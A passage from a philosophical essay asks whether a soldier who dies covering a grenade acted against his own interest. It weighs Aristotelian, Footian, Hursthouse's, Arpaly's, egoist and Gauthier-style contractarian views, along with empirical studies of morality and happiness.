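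Dying ends virtuous activity, so it is a strange way to maximise it. Kim answers that giving up one's life is the highest form of virtuous activity and can outweigh a lifetime of other virtuous acts, because the value of one's life is unique. This seems faithful to Aristotle, who says that the brave man is perhaps all the braver for giving up so much to do noble deeds. But if the act is great because of what he gives up, the loss has to be real, and the gain need not exceed it. Someone who spends all his savings on a present for a friend is extraordinarily generous, and the more he had saved the more generous he is, but it does not follow that giving the present made him better off.

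### A goal other than his own happiness

Other scholars doubt that the brave man is pursuing his own happiness. Zavaliy (2022), in *What Are We Fighting For?*, points out that courage differs from virtues like temperance and generosity because a man who keeps exercising it on the battlefield greatly reduces his chances of a happy life. A coward who throws away his shield and runs has a better chance, since one has to be alive to be happy. The brave man must therefore have some other goal.

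The brave man's goal might be the good of his city. Herodotus says that Leonidas, the Spartan king who stayed to face the Persian army at Thermopylae, reasoned that he would leave a great name and that Sparta's eudaimonia would not be blotted out. Zavaliy accepts that most Greeks would have thought a soldier died for the good of his city, but he reads Aristotle as an egoist who holds that a person's choices must ultimately benefit that person. He therefore tentatively concludes that the brave man's goal is honour, including glory after death. Aristotle allows that honours paid to a dead man may have some effect on whether he counts as happy.

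The obvious objection is that Aristotle ranks citizen soldiers who stand firm for the sake of honour just below the truly brave. Zavaliy replies that Aristotle can think their courage incomplete and still think honour a noble thing to want. That may be right, but honour cannot benefit the soldier on the grenade much. If nobody could tell after the blast which man had covered the grenade, he would get no glory, but his act would be just as brave.

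Roochnik has a more promising idea about what separates the citizen soldier from the brave man. A young soldier holds his ground because he cares how he looks to his comrades and elders. A mature one no longer depends on their opinion. He stays at his post because that is what he does and who he is, and leaving would betray himself. People who hid Jews from the Nazis said something similar, that they could not have done otherwise. This idea gives the soldier a goal that he can reach without surviving. But someone can do himself great harm by staying true to himself. So even if this was the soldier's goal and he achieved it, claim 4 may still be true.

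### McDowell on loss

Salmieri leaves open whether the right act is right because it is good for the agent, or good for the agent because it is right. He takes the question from McDowell's *The role of eudaimonia in Aristotle's Ethics* (1980). When Aristotle says that eudaimonia is activity in accordance with excellence, he is in effect equating two senses of "doing well", namely living as a good man would and living in one's own best interest. One way to defend the equation would be to start from interests, by finding standards of a desirable life that everybody accepts, based on desires any human being can be expected to have, and then showing that the virtuous life best meets those standards.

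McDowell thinks this gets Aristotle the wrong way round. He imagines one man saying that people should be just and charitable, and another answering that this is an ideal for weaklings and that a real man looks out for himself. They disagree about how a human being should live, and McDowell does not think a neutral measure of advantage will settle it. In his view, a person who has really taken in a conception of excellence understands advantage and loss through it. He would gain no genuine advantage by doing what excellence forbids, and he suffers no genuine loss by giving up what it requires him to, however desirable that is by other standards. So if courage required the soldier to give up his forty years, then on McDowell's view he did not lose by it, and claim 4 is false.

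In other papers McDowell describes how such a choice looks to a virtuous person. Normally, when we choose between two things, the reasons on the losing side still count. Someone who misses a concert to visit a friend in hospital had a reason to go to the concert, but a weaker one. McDowell thinks that when virtue clearly requires something, the requirement "silences" the reasons against it rather than outweighing them, so that in the circumstances they are not reasons at all. An honest man who could keep his job only by helping to frame a colleague would not see his salary as even a weak reason to do it.

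This could mean that the virtuous person is not tempted, or that he does not believe he has any reason to act otherwise. It is much easier to accept that he is not tempted. A brave man may never seriously consider taking cover and still know that he had a good reason to, since he would have lived. Aristotle's brave man seems to be like this, since he does not waver but is pained because he knows the value of what he is losing. A defender of silencing could consistently say that the lost years are worth grieving over even though, at that moment, they give him no reason to take cover. But the defender would then be conceding that the brave man has lost something worth grieving over, which is already most of what is needed to support claim 4 on the ordinary understanding of "better for him".

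McDowell had a reason for going further. Aristotle thinks a virtuous person is better than a merely self-controlled one, who has to fight himself to do the right thing. If a brave man has a strong reason to run, his courage can look like mere self-control. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that critics who think the absence of inner conflict is enough to tell the two apart are at most half right. It also explains that rejecting silencing would mean accepting that virtue can involve a loss.

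Roochnik, drawing on Stephen Leighton's work on Aristotle, describes how a brave man can feel fear without fighting it. A cyclist on a busy street is better off with some fear because it keeps her alert to car doors and sudden turns, and she does not struggle against it. A brave man's fear helps him in the same way. This explains how he differs from the self-controlled man, without denying that the danger gives him a reason to leave.

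Gardiner raises a more general problem in *Aristotle, egoism and the virtuous person's point of view*. It seems plain from moral experience that good people sometimes sacrifice their interests for others, and that this is reasonable. We also share some standards for what counts as a person's interest, and a theory that ignores them is no longer about self-interest. Gardiner allows that a virtuous person may see things about her own interests that other people cannot, at least until they change. But then the defender of virtue has to give reasons, beyond the virtuous person's moral beliefs, for thinking that what she sees is a fact about her interests.

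The weak point in using McDowell to answer the puzzle is his account of loss. Suppose we call something a "genuine loss" only if virtue did not require it. Claim 4 is then false, but the meaning of claim 3 has changed too. It now means that an act is rational only if no alternative is better for the agent by standards that already include the requirements of virtue. The egoist who found the soldier irrational never meant that. He can still ask why a sensible man would give up the years, the marriage and the work that the soldier did not have. McDowell may be right that nothing will satisfy the egoist on his own terms. But if so, it would be clearer to say that the egoist is wrong about what makes an act rational than to say that the soldier lost nothing.

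### Is virtuous living the same as flourishing?

Some people would say that living virtuously is the same as flourishing. If so, the soldier flourished completely until he died, and all he lost by dying was more time flourishing. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found it hard to accept that a man could be flourishing when he was hungry, in pain and without friends. She added that someone might say you at least have to stay alive to flourish.

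The soldier was alive when he acted, and a life can be good even though it has ended. But its length still matters. Aristotle says that happiness takes a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer. A life that ends at twenty may be admirable throughout and still be much less good for the person living it than it might have been.

The moral philosopher Brad Hooker tests whether something is a benefit in its own right by asking whether we feel sorry for people who lack it. We feel sorry for someone who has no friends, or whose life's work comes to nothing. When a successful crook enjoys his money into old age, we may be angry or disgusted, but we don't usually feel sorry for him because he is a crook. So virtue, unlike friendship, does not seem to be a basic part of well-being.

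The test is imperfect because dislike can drive out pity. We might not feel sorry for the crook if he were lonely either. It is fairer to ask about someone we love, and parents do grieve when a child turns out badly. But a parent can want her son to be good for his sake without thinking that it would benefit him, as in Barrett's example of the parent and the grown child. Hooker also thinks, according to Gardiner, that a person's own good gives him some reason to be virtuous, because being virtuous is a kind of achievement. Saving several lives is an achievement by almost any standard, so the soldier probably did gain something. We still pity him, though, and people say that he was only twenty even when they have no doubt that he acted well.

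A gentler version of the identification starts from the word "sacrifice", which comes from Latin words meaning to make holy. On this view, to sacrifice something is to dedicate it to a person, a community or a cause because of the good in it, and to live virtuously is to dedicate one's whole self. A virtuous man therefore never has to turn away from his own flourishing to sacrifice himself, and a soldier who covers the grenade completes the dedication he was already making.

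This is a convincing description of a certain kind of person, and it explains why some heroes find nothing remarkable in what they did. But a nurse who works until she is seventy has also dedicated her life in this sense, and she got to live it. Since "dedicated" applies equally to her and to the soldier, we cannot use it to determine whether he lost anything.

### The comrade whom no grenade tests

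Suppose the soldier has a comrade who is equally virtuous, the same age, and likely to do well in life. The comrade is on leave on the day of the accident and never faces a grenade. He lives another forty years, brings up children, keeps his promises, and is brave when he falls ill. Whose life was better for the man who lived it?

If a person benefits from *having* the virtues, the soldier gained nothing by jumping, because he would have been just as virtuous if he had been the one on leave. If the benefit comes from *exercising* them, as Aristotle thinks, the soldier benefits from one very great act and his comrade from forty years of smaller ones. On Kim's account, the soldier's act can outweigh all of his comrade's, so the comrade was the less fortunate of the two.

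It is hard to believe that a brave death is the greater good for the soldier when we think about what a friend would hope for. Suppose a live grenade has already fallen among the squad, several men are equally ready to cover it, and whoever does so will save the rest. Aristotle says that a person's best friend wishes him well for his own sake. The soldier's best friend, at a safe distance, hopes desperately that one of the others will cover it. Aristotle also says that a good man may give up a noble action to his friend, since it can be nobler to be the cause of his friend's acting than to act himself. That makes sense for money or public office. But a soldier who held back so that his friend could have the glorious death would not be generous, as he would be if dying were the greater good.

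Aristotle cannot easily say that the friend is not virtuous enough to see what is good for the soldier, because his brave man feels the same way about his own death, and more strongly the more virtuous he is.

So the comrade had the better life, and the soldier had terrible luck. Salmieri could agree, since his official might also have been better off in other circumstances. Claim 4 compares covering the grenade with taking cover in the same circumstances, so we have to imagine the soldier taking cover and living on. He would have much the same forty years as his comrade, with the same chances to be kind, honest and brave. He would also have the grief and guilt the egoist appealed to, though these would seldom spoil a whole life.

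Salmieri's argument about the official gives no further reason to think that the later years of Urmson's soldier would be worthless to him. An official who refuses to leave at the end of his term does wrong, and whatever he does with his power afterwards is part of that wrong. The same might be true of a Greek soldier who dropped his shield and ran, leaving a gap in the line. Aristotle has this sort of conduct in mind when he says that the brave man stands firm because it would be shameful not to. Urmson's soldier leaves no post and does no wrong by taking cover, so his later years would not be part of a wrong.

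Perhaps a perfectly brave man would not see taking cover as an option, and would feel he had betrayed himself if he did it. That feeling would make the rest of his life worse. But one failure in three seconds does not destroy a character that took twenty years to form, and he would have decades to act bravely again.

The soldier did something great, and if achievements benefit people, it benefited him. He still lost more than he gained, so claim 4 is true of him. This does not show that courage was a bad trait for him to have. His comrade had the same courage and lived well with it, and nobody could have known beforehand which of them would face a grenade. When the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse calls the virtues a person's best bet for a flourishing life, her claim is about the traits themselves.

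## Are the virtues good for the people who have them?

The courage that led to the soldier's death could also have brought him years of friendship and self-respect. People who think about how to live, or how to bring up a child, think mostly about traits rather than single acts. If courage usually benefits those who have it, then virtue is in their interest, and the soldier was unlucky that his courage led to his death.

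### Foot's defence of justice

Foot defended a view of this kind in "Moral Beliefs" (1958–9). Many philosophers at the time held that a moral judgement expresses the speaker's attitude, so that no fact could oblige anyone to accept one. Foot replied that people cannot decide for themselves what counts as a good quality, any more than they can decide what counts as an injury. An injured hand is bad for anyone, because he needs his hands for nearly everything. She thought that everyone needs courage, temperance and prudence in the same way. Whatever a man's plans are, he will sometimes have to face something he fears or turn down something he would like, and he will have trouble carrying out his plans if he can't.

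Justice is harder, because it seems to benefit everyone except the just man. Foot took up the challenge as Plato posed it and said that if justice does him no good, the people who recommend it to him as a virtue are committing a fraud. She then asked how the unjust man is supposed to live. If he openly cheats and robs whenever it suits him, others will treat him as an enemy, and nobody is strong enough to hold off everybody. If he hides what he is, he must always be on his guard, and people are good at seeing through one another.

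Justice can be ruinous. Foot's example is a man who faces death on a criminal charge and could escape by getting an innocent person convicted. A just man refuses. Foot grants that his justice brings disaster on him, but says that he had as good a reason as anyone else to be just. She thinks people find this puzzling because they look at single just acts in isolation. On her account, a man who is ready to be unjust whenever the gain is large enough does not have the virtue of justice at all.

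Foot later wrote that her early view broke down over justice, since a just person must be prepared to act against his own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* records a reply on her behalf by the philosopher Gavin Lawrence, who points out that she had already allowed for this, because she defended justice as contributing to a person's interest in general, not every time.

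The Welsh philosopher D. Z. Phillips thought the whole approach was wrong. In "Does It Pay to Be Good?", a reply to Foot from the mid-1960s, he complained that she had turned virtue into a mere means. Someone who acts justly for the benefits cares about the benefits and not about justice. If Phillips is right, we misdescribe a man who dies rather than betray an innocent person by saying that he adopted a sound policy that turned out badly for him.

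Foot answers part of this well. A mother may want her son to have friends because people with friends have better lives, but the son does not have to choose his friends for that reason, and he will make poor friends if he does. In the same way, the benefits of justice may be a reason to want to be just, even if the just man doesn't think about them when he acts.

The objection has more force when circumstances change. In an occupied country where informers prosper and honest people go to prison, justice may harm just people more than it helps them for years. Foot's argument would then seem to give parents a reason to bring up informers. She could say that occupations end and that informers come to grief when they do, but that isn't always so. Phillips can simply say that justice is as much a virtue there as anywhere else.

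### The doctor's regimen

Hursthouse developed the idea in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) by comparing virtue to good medical advice. Arpaly quotes the comparison at length in *It Ain't Necessarily So* before arguing against it. A doctor tells a patient to give up smoking, take regular exercise and drink less. The patient does all this and gets lung cancer anyway. He can't complain that the doctor was wrong, because they both knew that the regimen guaranteed nothing. Following it was still the only sensible thing to do if he wanted to be healthy.

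The regimen isn't necessary for a long life either. Hursthouse mentions a Frenchwoman who had reached 120 and had given up smoking at 115. Similarly, she says, some wicked people do well, such as the Nazis who escaped to Argentina. She claims that the virtues are the only reliable bet for someone who wants to flourish, and that no rival regimen is even plausible. To refute her, an opponent would have to show that evil regularly does better than virtue.

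Hursthouse applies this to people who die because of their virtue. She says that she might die early, or have her life ruined, "precisely because of my virtue", and that the advice would still have been good. She uses "flourishing" in something close to the ordinary sense, which includes what she calls the smile factor, the usual signs that someone is happy with her life. She describes a cartoon in which a gloomy, pious figure calls a cheerfully drunk woman unhappy, and she takes it as a fair criticism of any philosopher whose idea of flourishing leaves out the smiling. She also refuses to say that a virtuous woman who has lost all her children is flourishing in a way that only the virtuous can see. So she disagrees with McDowell about loss, and she can accept claim 4 without difficulty.

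The medical comparison is imperfect because the patient gets cancer in spite of the regimen, while the soldier dies because of his courage. A vaccine that very rarely kills is a closer parallel. Parents can have excellent reason to give it to their child, and if theirs is the one in a million who dies of it, that does not show that they chose badly.

### The man who is good enough

When Hursthouse argues that virtue benefits the people who have it, she mostly compares virtuous people with criminals and with people who care only about money and power. But Arpaly reports that Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, pointed out that most of us are somewhere between virtuous and wicked. Comparing virtuous people with those in between is a better test of how much virtue is good for us.

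Arpaly grants that flourishing villains are about as rare as centenarians who smoke, but her argument concerns the morally mediocre person, whose character reliably leads him to do wrong on some ordinary occasions but never to do anything truly evil. He bends the truth, but he wouldn't conspire to send a business rival to prison. He isn't generous, but he will buy a single box of fundraiser cookies.

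She also accepts Hursthouse's standard of evidence, which requires that the wrongdoing come from a settled character and reliably benefit the person. The case of a man who happens to meet the love of his life because he is late for work would prove nothing.

Her example is Frank, who has a creative, well-paid job at a technology company. He leaves the dull parts to his subordinates and has quietly taken credit for some of their work. Once he called in sick to get out of a boring meeting and spent the day playing with his small daughter. He cheated on his first wife for years, lied about it well, and left her when he fell in love with Felicia. He is devoted to Felicia, is loyal and generous to her, his daughter and two close friends, and loves playing jazz. He gives to charity for the tax deduction, doesn't ask where his clothes come from, and watches as little news as possible because it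 upsets him. He feels hardly any guilt, and he tells Felicia that he would not trade his life for anyone else's.

Arpaly thinks that a good life depends on some concern for one's own well-being, on loving particular people, and on pursuits valued for their own sake. Frank has all of these, and each can conflict with morality. Hursthouse's strongest reply is that loving relationships such as friendship and marriage require trust, and so seem to require honesty and unselfishness. But they require these only towards one's own friends and family. Arpaly compares Frank to people who eat beef and are utterly devoted to their dogs. She says that some of her own friends download music illegally, stretch the truth on their tax returns and miss deadlines they have firmly promised to meet, and that this has never made her doubt them as friends.

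Suppose Frank could press a button and become a decent man all round, honest with his employers, fair to his subordinates, and worried about strangers and injustice. He may well have moral reasons to press it. Arpaly asks whether pressing it would be better *for him*, and she sees no clear reason to think so. His more virtuous friends look tired and tense and sleep badly.

Hursthouse also argues from how people bring up children. Parents tell their children to be honest and kind much as they tell them to eat their vegetables, for the child's own good, and they don't say "mostly honest". Arpaly replies that the advice becomes more mixed in the teens, a point she credits to Copp and Sobel, and that parents aren't consistent with small children either. She remembers a story popular with Israeli kindergarten teachers, in which a girl in a new white dress helps a poor old man carry his coal. The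 coal stains the dress, the girl is terrified of what her parents will say, and an angel turns the stains to gold. The children who heard it understood that the angel was protecting her from her parents. Arpaly adds that parents can safely preach perfect virtue because they know they won't get it. She doubts that a button that made one's child morally perfect would be as popular as one that gave the child lifelong health, a happy marriage and a good living.

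The part of Arpaly's paper that matters most for the soldier is about what follows from comparing virtue with health. Exercise can be excessive, but once it starts to damage a person it is no longer a healthy habit, so nobody can have habits that are too healthy. If virtue is related to flourishing as healthy habits are to health, then nobody can be too virtuous. But if one cigarette a week turned out to be good for people, doctors would have to stop recommending total abstinence. Similarly, if a little selfishness makes a life go better, a person without any is following a worse regimen. Arpaly concludes that a strong tendency to heroism well beyond duty would then be a vice.

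She does not press this point and returns to Frank, because heroes are rare and people disagree about what heroism demands. But the soldier is a hero. If his readiness to die for his squad was worse for him than a more moderate courage would have been, then on the health analogy it was not a virtue. Claim 1 would then be false, at least if his act is virtuous only because it is the kind of thing a virtue leads people to do.

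Hursthouse need not accept this. In *The Reward of Virtue*, Stoner (2011) sets out three claims Hursthouse makes about the virtues: they benefit the people who have them, they make those people good human beings, and these two facts are connected. Extreme courage could therefore count as a virtue because it makes someone a good human being, even if a little less courage would be better for them. This is a reasonable position, but it weakens the comparison with medicine, because a doctor has no reason to recommend more exercise than is good for the patient.

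### Are more moral people happier?

Frank is fictional, and Arpaly decided how well his life would go. She says that many flourishing people she knows are like him, and she calls the question "quasi-empirical". Psychologists have started to collect evidence on it.

Goodness is hard to measure, since people are not very reliable judges of their own. Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier?*, relied on reputation instead. According to Sun's account of the work in Psyche, *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, they asked Americans which personality traits mattered most morally, and the answers were compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability. People who knew each participant then rated him or her on these traits, while the participants reported their own happiness and how meaningful their lives felt.

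Friends, relatives and partners rated American undergraduates in two samples, of 221 and 286 students. Students with better reputations tended to find their lives more meaningful, and in one of the samples they were also happier. In China, 711 engineers who worked in small teams rated one another confidentially, and those whose colleagues thought better of them reported more happiness and more meaning. To include people from the extremes, the researchers in the last study asked Americans to name two of the most moral people they knew, two of the least moral and two who were about average. Then 281 of these people reported on their own lives and named others who could rate them. The more moral people were again happier. The results mostly held up when the researchers controlled for religiosity, other demographic differences and how much the raters liked the person.

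Frank would probably have scored very well in the study of students, because the raters there were people close to the students. Felicia and his two friends know they can count on him, so they would rate him highly for loyalty and compassion, and his happiness would count as evidence that virtue is good for the people who have it. The study of engineers is a better test, because even a charming man is unlikely to fool everyone on a small team if he dodges work and takes credit for what others have done. Engineers whose colleagues thought well of them were happier, which is some evidence against Arpaly. But she specifically doubts that going from fairly good to very good makes people any happier, and an upward trend across a whole group may still level off in that range.

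*Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being* (Goering, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) pools 27 studies of moral identity, which is how central being fair, caring and honest is to a person's idea of himself. Its correlation with well-being was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow the usual bell curve, someone in the top half for moral identity has about a 59 per cent chance of being in the top half for well-being, against 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation with life satisfaction, which is closest to what Frank reports when he says he wouldn't trade his life, was only 0.15, which lowers that chance to about 55 per cent. People rate their own moral identity, so those with a rosy view of everything may score high on both measures.

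Taking morality seriously can also be a burden. Taher, Goutallier and colleagues (2025), in *The (Un)Happy Moralist?*, surveyed 149 students at an Australian university. Those with a stronger moral identity generally reported higher well-being, but those who noticed moral issues everywhere brooded more and were worse off on some measures. A fourteen-day diary study of 118 people found the same link with brooding. The samples were small and the work was exploratory, but the people who saw moral issues everywhere resemble Frank's sleepless friends. Perhaps it is good for people to be decent but not to think about it all the time.

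*Is Virtue Good for You?* (2025) describes two studies of compassion, patience and self-control, based on 43,164 reports on particular moments from 1,218 people. Among adolescents, all three virtues went with higher well-being. Among adults, they went with a greater sense of meaning, but the results for pleasant and unpleasant feelings were more mixed. In *Aristotle was right* (2026), an article on his team's findings, Prinzing explains that situations that call for these virtues are unpleasant, but that exercising the virtues seems to help people cope. A soldier who dies covering a grenade does not get this benefit.

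None of these studies shows that becoming a better person makes anyone happier. Sun and Prinzing both say that being happier may make people better, plausibly because a miserable person has less attention to spare for others. Reputation is also an imperfect guide to character. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson separate the view of a person that she shares with those who know her from the views that only she or only they hold. Friends' ratings combine the shared view with the friends' own, and some of the friends' own view may just be a response to her cheerfulness.

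Another limit, which matters more for the soldier, is that only living people can fill in a questionnaire about their happiness. A study of courage that used these methods would include people who had benefited from their courage but leave out those who had died because of it. Few people die because of their virtues, so counting the dead would barely change the averages in most populations, but it might change them a good deal in an army at war.

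### Can the agent's own good define virtue?

On Stoner's view, which he calls character egoism, the virtues are the traits that reliably promote the well-being of the person who has them. He proposes this because he finds the link between virtue and self-interest mysterious in the tradition that starts from Aristotle, where the virtues are the traits that make someone an excellent human being. Being excellent of one's kind need not be good for one. A bodyguard who stops a bullet has done her job perfectly, as has a canary that dies at the first whiff of gas in a mine, but neither has secured her own good. Stoner thinks that people who began by asking which traits are good for them would end up with something very like the traditional list of virtues, including honesty and justice.

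This theory is about traits, so it does not require anyone to calculate his advantage before each act, and Stoner argues that it escapes the standard objections to ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for himself. On this theory, the traits worth cultivating can also differ from person to person. A poet, for instance, should cultivate an emotional sensitivity that would badly impair a military commander.

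Frank is a problem for this theory. If his knack for dodging dull work reliably improves his life, the theory makes it a virtue, though most people would not call it one. Stoner devotes a chapter to a similar character, the "sensible knave" imagined by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who is generally honest but cheats when it is safe. Stoner looks for the answer in trust and friendship. But as Arpaly argues, a man can keep his friends' trust while cheating people who are not his friends.

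A character egoist can respond to the soldier's case in two ways. One is to say that courage and devotion to one's friends reliably, though not always, promote well-being, and that the soldier acted from real virtues that in this case were bad for him. The other is to say that courage is good for people only up to a point, and that a readiness to die when duty does not require it goes past that point. On this second view, that readiness is not a virtue, and claim 1 is false.

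Stoner's point about variety makes the second option hard to avoid. A schoolteacher will never see a live grenade, so being the sort of person who would throw herself on one does her no harm. A soldier at the front may see several. If virtues are the traits that serve the individual, the teacher has more reason than the soldier to be that brave. Soldiers do benefit from courage, because men who trust one another with their lives are safer and closer. Even so, it would be strange if being likely to need heroic courage turned it from a virtue into a fault.

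Ayn Rand goes further in "The Objectivist Ethics" (1961). She argues that the standard of value is the life proper to a rational being, that each person's own life is his highest purpose, and that virtues such as honesty, justice and productive work are the means by which he gains and keeps what he values. For Rand, rational action and self-interested action coincide, so she accepts claims 2 and 3 and has to reject one of the others. Which one depends on what the soldier's comrades mean to him.

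In "The Ethics of Emergencies" (1963), Rand says that a person should try to save a drowning stranger only when the danger to himself is minimal. She thinks it is wrong to take a great risk for a stranger, and that only a lack of self-esteem could lead someone to do it. But a man may give his life for his wife, because life without her might be unbearable to him. He gives up a lesser value for a greater one, which is not a sacrifice by Rand's definition.

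If the soldier could not have borne to live without his friends, Rand would say that he had no better alternative, and she would deny claim 4. That answer depends on the same doubtful prediction about the survivor's life as the egoist's story about guilt. If the others were recruits he had met that week, she would have to say that he threw away his life for people worth less to him than his own life, and she would deny claim 1.

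That is consistent, but it conflicts with whom we admire. People admire a man who dies for recruits he hardly knows at least as much as they admire one who dies for his closest friends, and perhaps more. Copp and Sobel make a similar point against Michael Slote, who bases ethics on a balance between caring for intimates and caring for people in general. They say there would be something appalling about a father who didn't care for his children, but that caring for them is only what we expect, while caring for strangers is admirable. A follower of Rand can answer that this admiration is the mistake Rand is trying to correct. But then Rand needs a strong independent reason to believe that virtue consists in serving oneself, and until she provides one, our admiration for the soldier counts against her theory.

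### What is an average benefit worth to the soldier?

Suppose that courage is good for most people who have it. Foot would say that the soldier could not have enjoyed its benefits while being ready to abandon it when it demanded too great a sacrifice. This is convincing for justice, because a man who would frame an innocent person if enough were at stake is not just. It is less convincing for the grenade. A prudent soldier might hold his post, carry in the wounded under fire and never abandon a friend to whom he owed help, but still not throw himself on a grenade when duty does not require it. Nobody would call him a coward. He has courage, though it is limited, and he presumably gets most of its benefits.

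The prudent soldier seems to have the better regimen, but how much better depends on how often the limit matters. If someone has one chance in a hundred thousand of ever facing such a grenade, and would lose forty years by covering it, then his readiness to do so shortens his life by about three and a half hours on average. Almost any benefit of having no limit would make up for that. Perhaps people who set no limit to what they would do for their friends have slightly better friendships, or perhaps it is hard to be wholehearted while keeping a list of exceptions. If the chance is one in a hundred, as it might be in some wars, the average loss is nearly five months, and the benefits would have to be much larger.

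So unlimited courage may be a good bet for most people but a poor one for some soldiers. It could well have been a good bet for Urmson's soldier, because his squad was only practising and accidents of that kind are rare. A parent who knew the odds could reasonably have hoped that he would grow up to be that brave.

But when the grenade lands, the average has nothing to do with what is best for him. Courage has already brought him benefits such as friendships and the respect of the other men. He will have had these whether he jumps or takes cover, so they cannot make one choice better than the other. He gets the next forty years only if he takes cover. Likewise, it was right to give a vaccine that kills one child in a million, but its average benefit does not make it good for the child who died.

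Foot and Hursthouse agree that a man whose virtue kills him has suffered a disaster. They claim only that he had good reason to be the kind of man he was. This leaves open whether he also had a reason to act bravely on the one occasion when doing so was ruinous for him.

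## If it pays to be brave, is the brave act rational?

A soldier who is ready to cover a grenade lowers his own life expectancy, but the same readiness in the men around him raises it. If he can have their readiness only by sharing it, being that brave may serve his interests very well. One might then infer that covering the grenade is rational too, because it is what a man with a sensible character does. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier defended this kind of inference, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit spent years arguing against it.

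### A squad of eight

Suppose eight men know that a grenade will land among them one day, and each is equally likely to be the nearest. If the nearest man takes cover, he lives and four of the other seven die. If he throws himself on the grenade, only he dies. The numbers are invented.

If all eight would take cover, a man is safe when he is nearest the grenade, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise he has four chances in seven of dying, so his overall risk is 7/8 × 4/7, or 1/2. If all eight would fall on the grenade, he dies only when he is nearest, so his risk is 1/8. Before the grenade lands, even a completely selfish man should prefer the squad in which everyone would fall on it.

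Then the grenade lands, and one of the eight soldiers is nearest. He will certainly live if he takes cover and certainly die if he doesn't. It is as if the eight had agreed to draw lots, and the loser could see the result and still back out.

Each man can also do better than 1/8, if the others are brave and he isn't:

| His risk of death | The other seven would cover it | The other seven would take cover |
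|---|---|---|
| He would cover it | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| He would take cover | 0 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others would do, his own willingness adds 1/8 to his risk. Each comrade's willingness lowers it by 1/14, so all seven together lower it by 1/2. He would most like, then, to be the one coward among seven heroes. But every man can work this out, and if they all act on it, each man's risk is back at 1/2. Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of course notes, finds the same pattern in a battle. Each soldier does better to run whether or not the army stands, yet he would rather everyone fought than everyone ran.

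In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) asked whether a moral system could be good for everyone who lives by it and still require acts that leave the person who does them permanently worse off. He used a disarmament pact between two nations to show that it could. Even when violations could be hidden, each nation gains more from the other's compliance than it loses by its own, but each would do better still to violate the pact in secret. The squad has the same structure, because each man gains 1/2 from the others' willingness and loses 1/8 by his own. Gauthier concluded at the time that each of us has a selfish reason to want everyone to be moral, but that this gives no individual a reason to be moral himself. He thought it would be paradoxical if advantage alone could justify accepting a real disadvantage.

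### The Foole and the sensible knave

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had tried to give the individual such a reason. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he takes up the argument of someone he calls the Foole, who says that each man's preservation is his own business, so it cannot be against reason to break an agreement when breaking it benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can defend himself alone. A man who lets it be known that he thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay with them only if they misjudge him. He cannot sensibly count on that, so Hobbes concludes that cheating them is unreasonable even if it happens to benefit him.

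This is good advice for someone who wants to join the squad, but it does not help once the grenade has landed. If the others throw a man out for taking cover, he is still better off than if he had died. Hobbes also relies on a government to punish people who break agreements, and he says the punishment must outweigh what they gain. Here the gain is the man's life. Even if the army shot him for taking cover, he would have lived a few weeks longer. Hobbes concludes that justice is a rule of reason because it forbids us to do anything "destructive to our life", and covering a grenade would almost certainly kill him.

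Hume's sensible knave is harder to keep out, because he cheats only when it is safe and doesn't announce his views. He trains with the others, says what they say and enjoys their trust. Hume expects that most knaves will eventually be tempted too far and lose everyone's trust. But a squad's rule about grenades may apply only once, so the knave has to cheat only on that occasion, and he can tell the three other survivors that he froze.

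Hume admits that it is difficult to convince a man who feels no reluctance to cheat. He tells everyone else that honesty brings peace of mind and the pleasure of looking back on one's own conduct, which knaves give up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This is persuasive when the cheat gains only money. But a soldier who takes cover gains forty years of life, and one who covers the grenade doesn't live to enjoy looking back on what he did.

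### Caring only for oneself

The knave may still be making a mistake about his life as a whole. Hume imagines a man who can design his own character and must decide which desires to base his happiness on. Hume thinks the man should choose benevolence and friendship, because they are pleasant to feel whatever happens and win other people's goodwill.

Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, describes a further step, which he calls the Paradox of Self-interest. A person will probably have a richer life if he cares about some things besides his own good strongly enough that he sometimes knowingly does what is worse for himself. For example, a man who is loyal to his friends only when it benefits him will miss much of what makes friendship worth having, even if they never find out. So a man who cares only about himself has a selfish reason to become someone who also cares about other things.

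Hooker doubts that this reason extends to morality as a whole. He argues that it is in most people's interest to care about a fairly small number of others, but perhaps not about people in general. He also thinks that a person would probably be better off if his moral dispositions were not strong enough to win every time. On this view, caring about seven comrades is well within the soldier's interest, but caring enough to die for them probably is not. The character that serves him best might be a devotion that ran deep for years but gave way when the grenade landed. Whether he could have such a character and still keep his comrades' trust depends partly on how well they can judge it.

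### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of choice with a story about a party. Jane wants to go only if Brian won't be there. If Brian will be there unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate a fact that doesn't depend on her. Gauthier calls this parametric choice. If Brian wants to go only if Jane is going, each has to guess what the other expects, and the choice is strategic. Gauthier thinks that egoism works well for parametric choice but defeats itself in strategic choice, where egoists get less of what they want than some non-egoists do.

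David Gauthier developed the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time. A constrained maximiser does the same, except that he keeps mutually beneficial agreements, even when he would gain more by breaking them, as long as he expects the other parties to keep them. If people can tell the two apart, they will make agreements with the constrained maximiser and exclude the straightforward one. The constrained maximiser therefore does better, because he gets to make agreements, even though keeping each one leaves him worse off than breaking it would.

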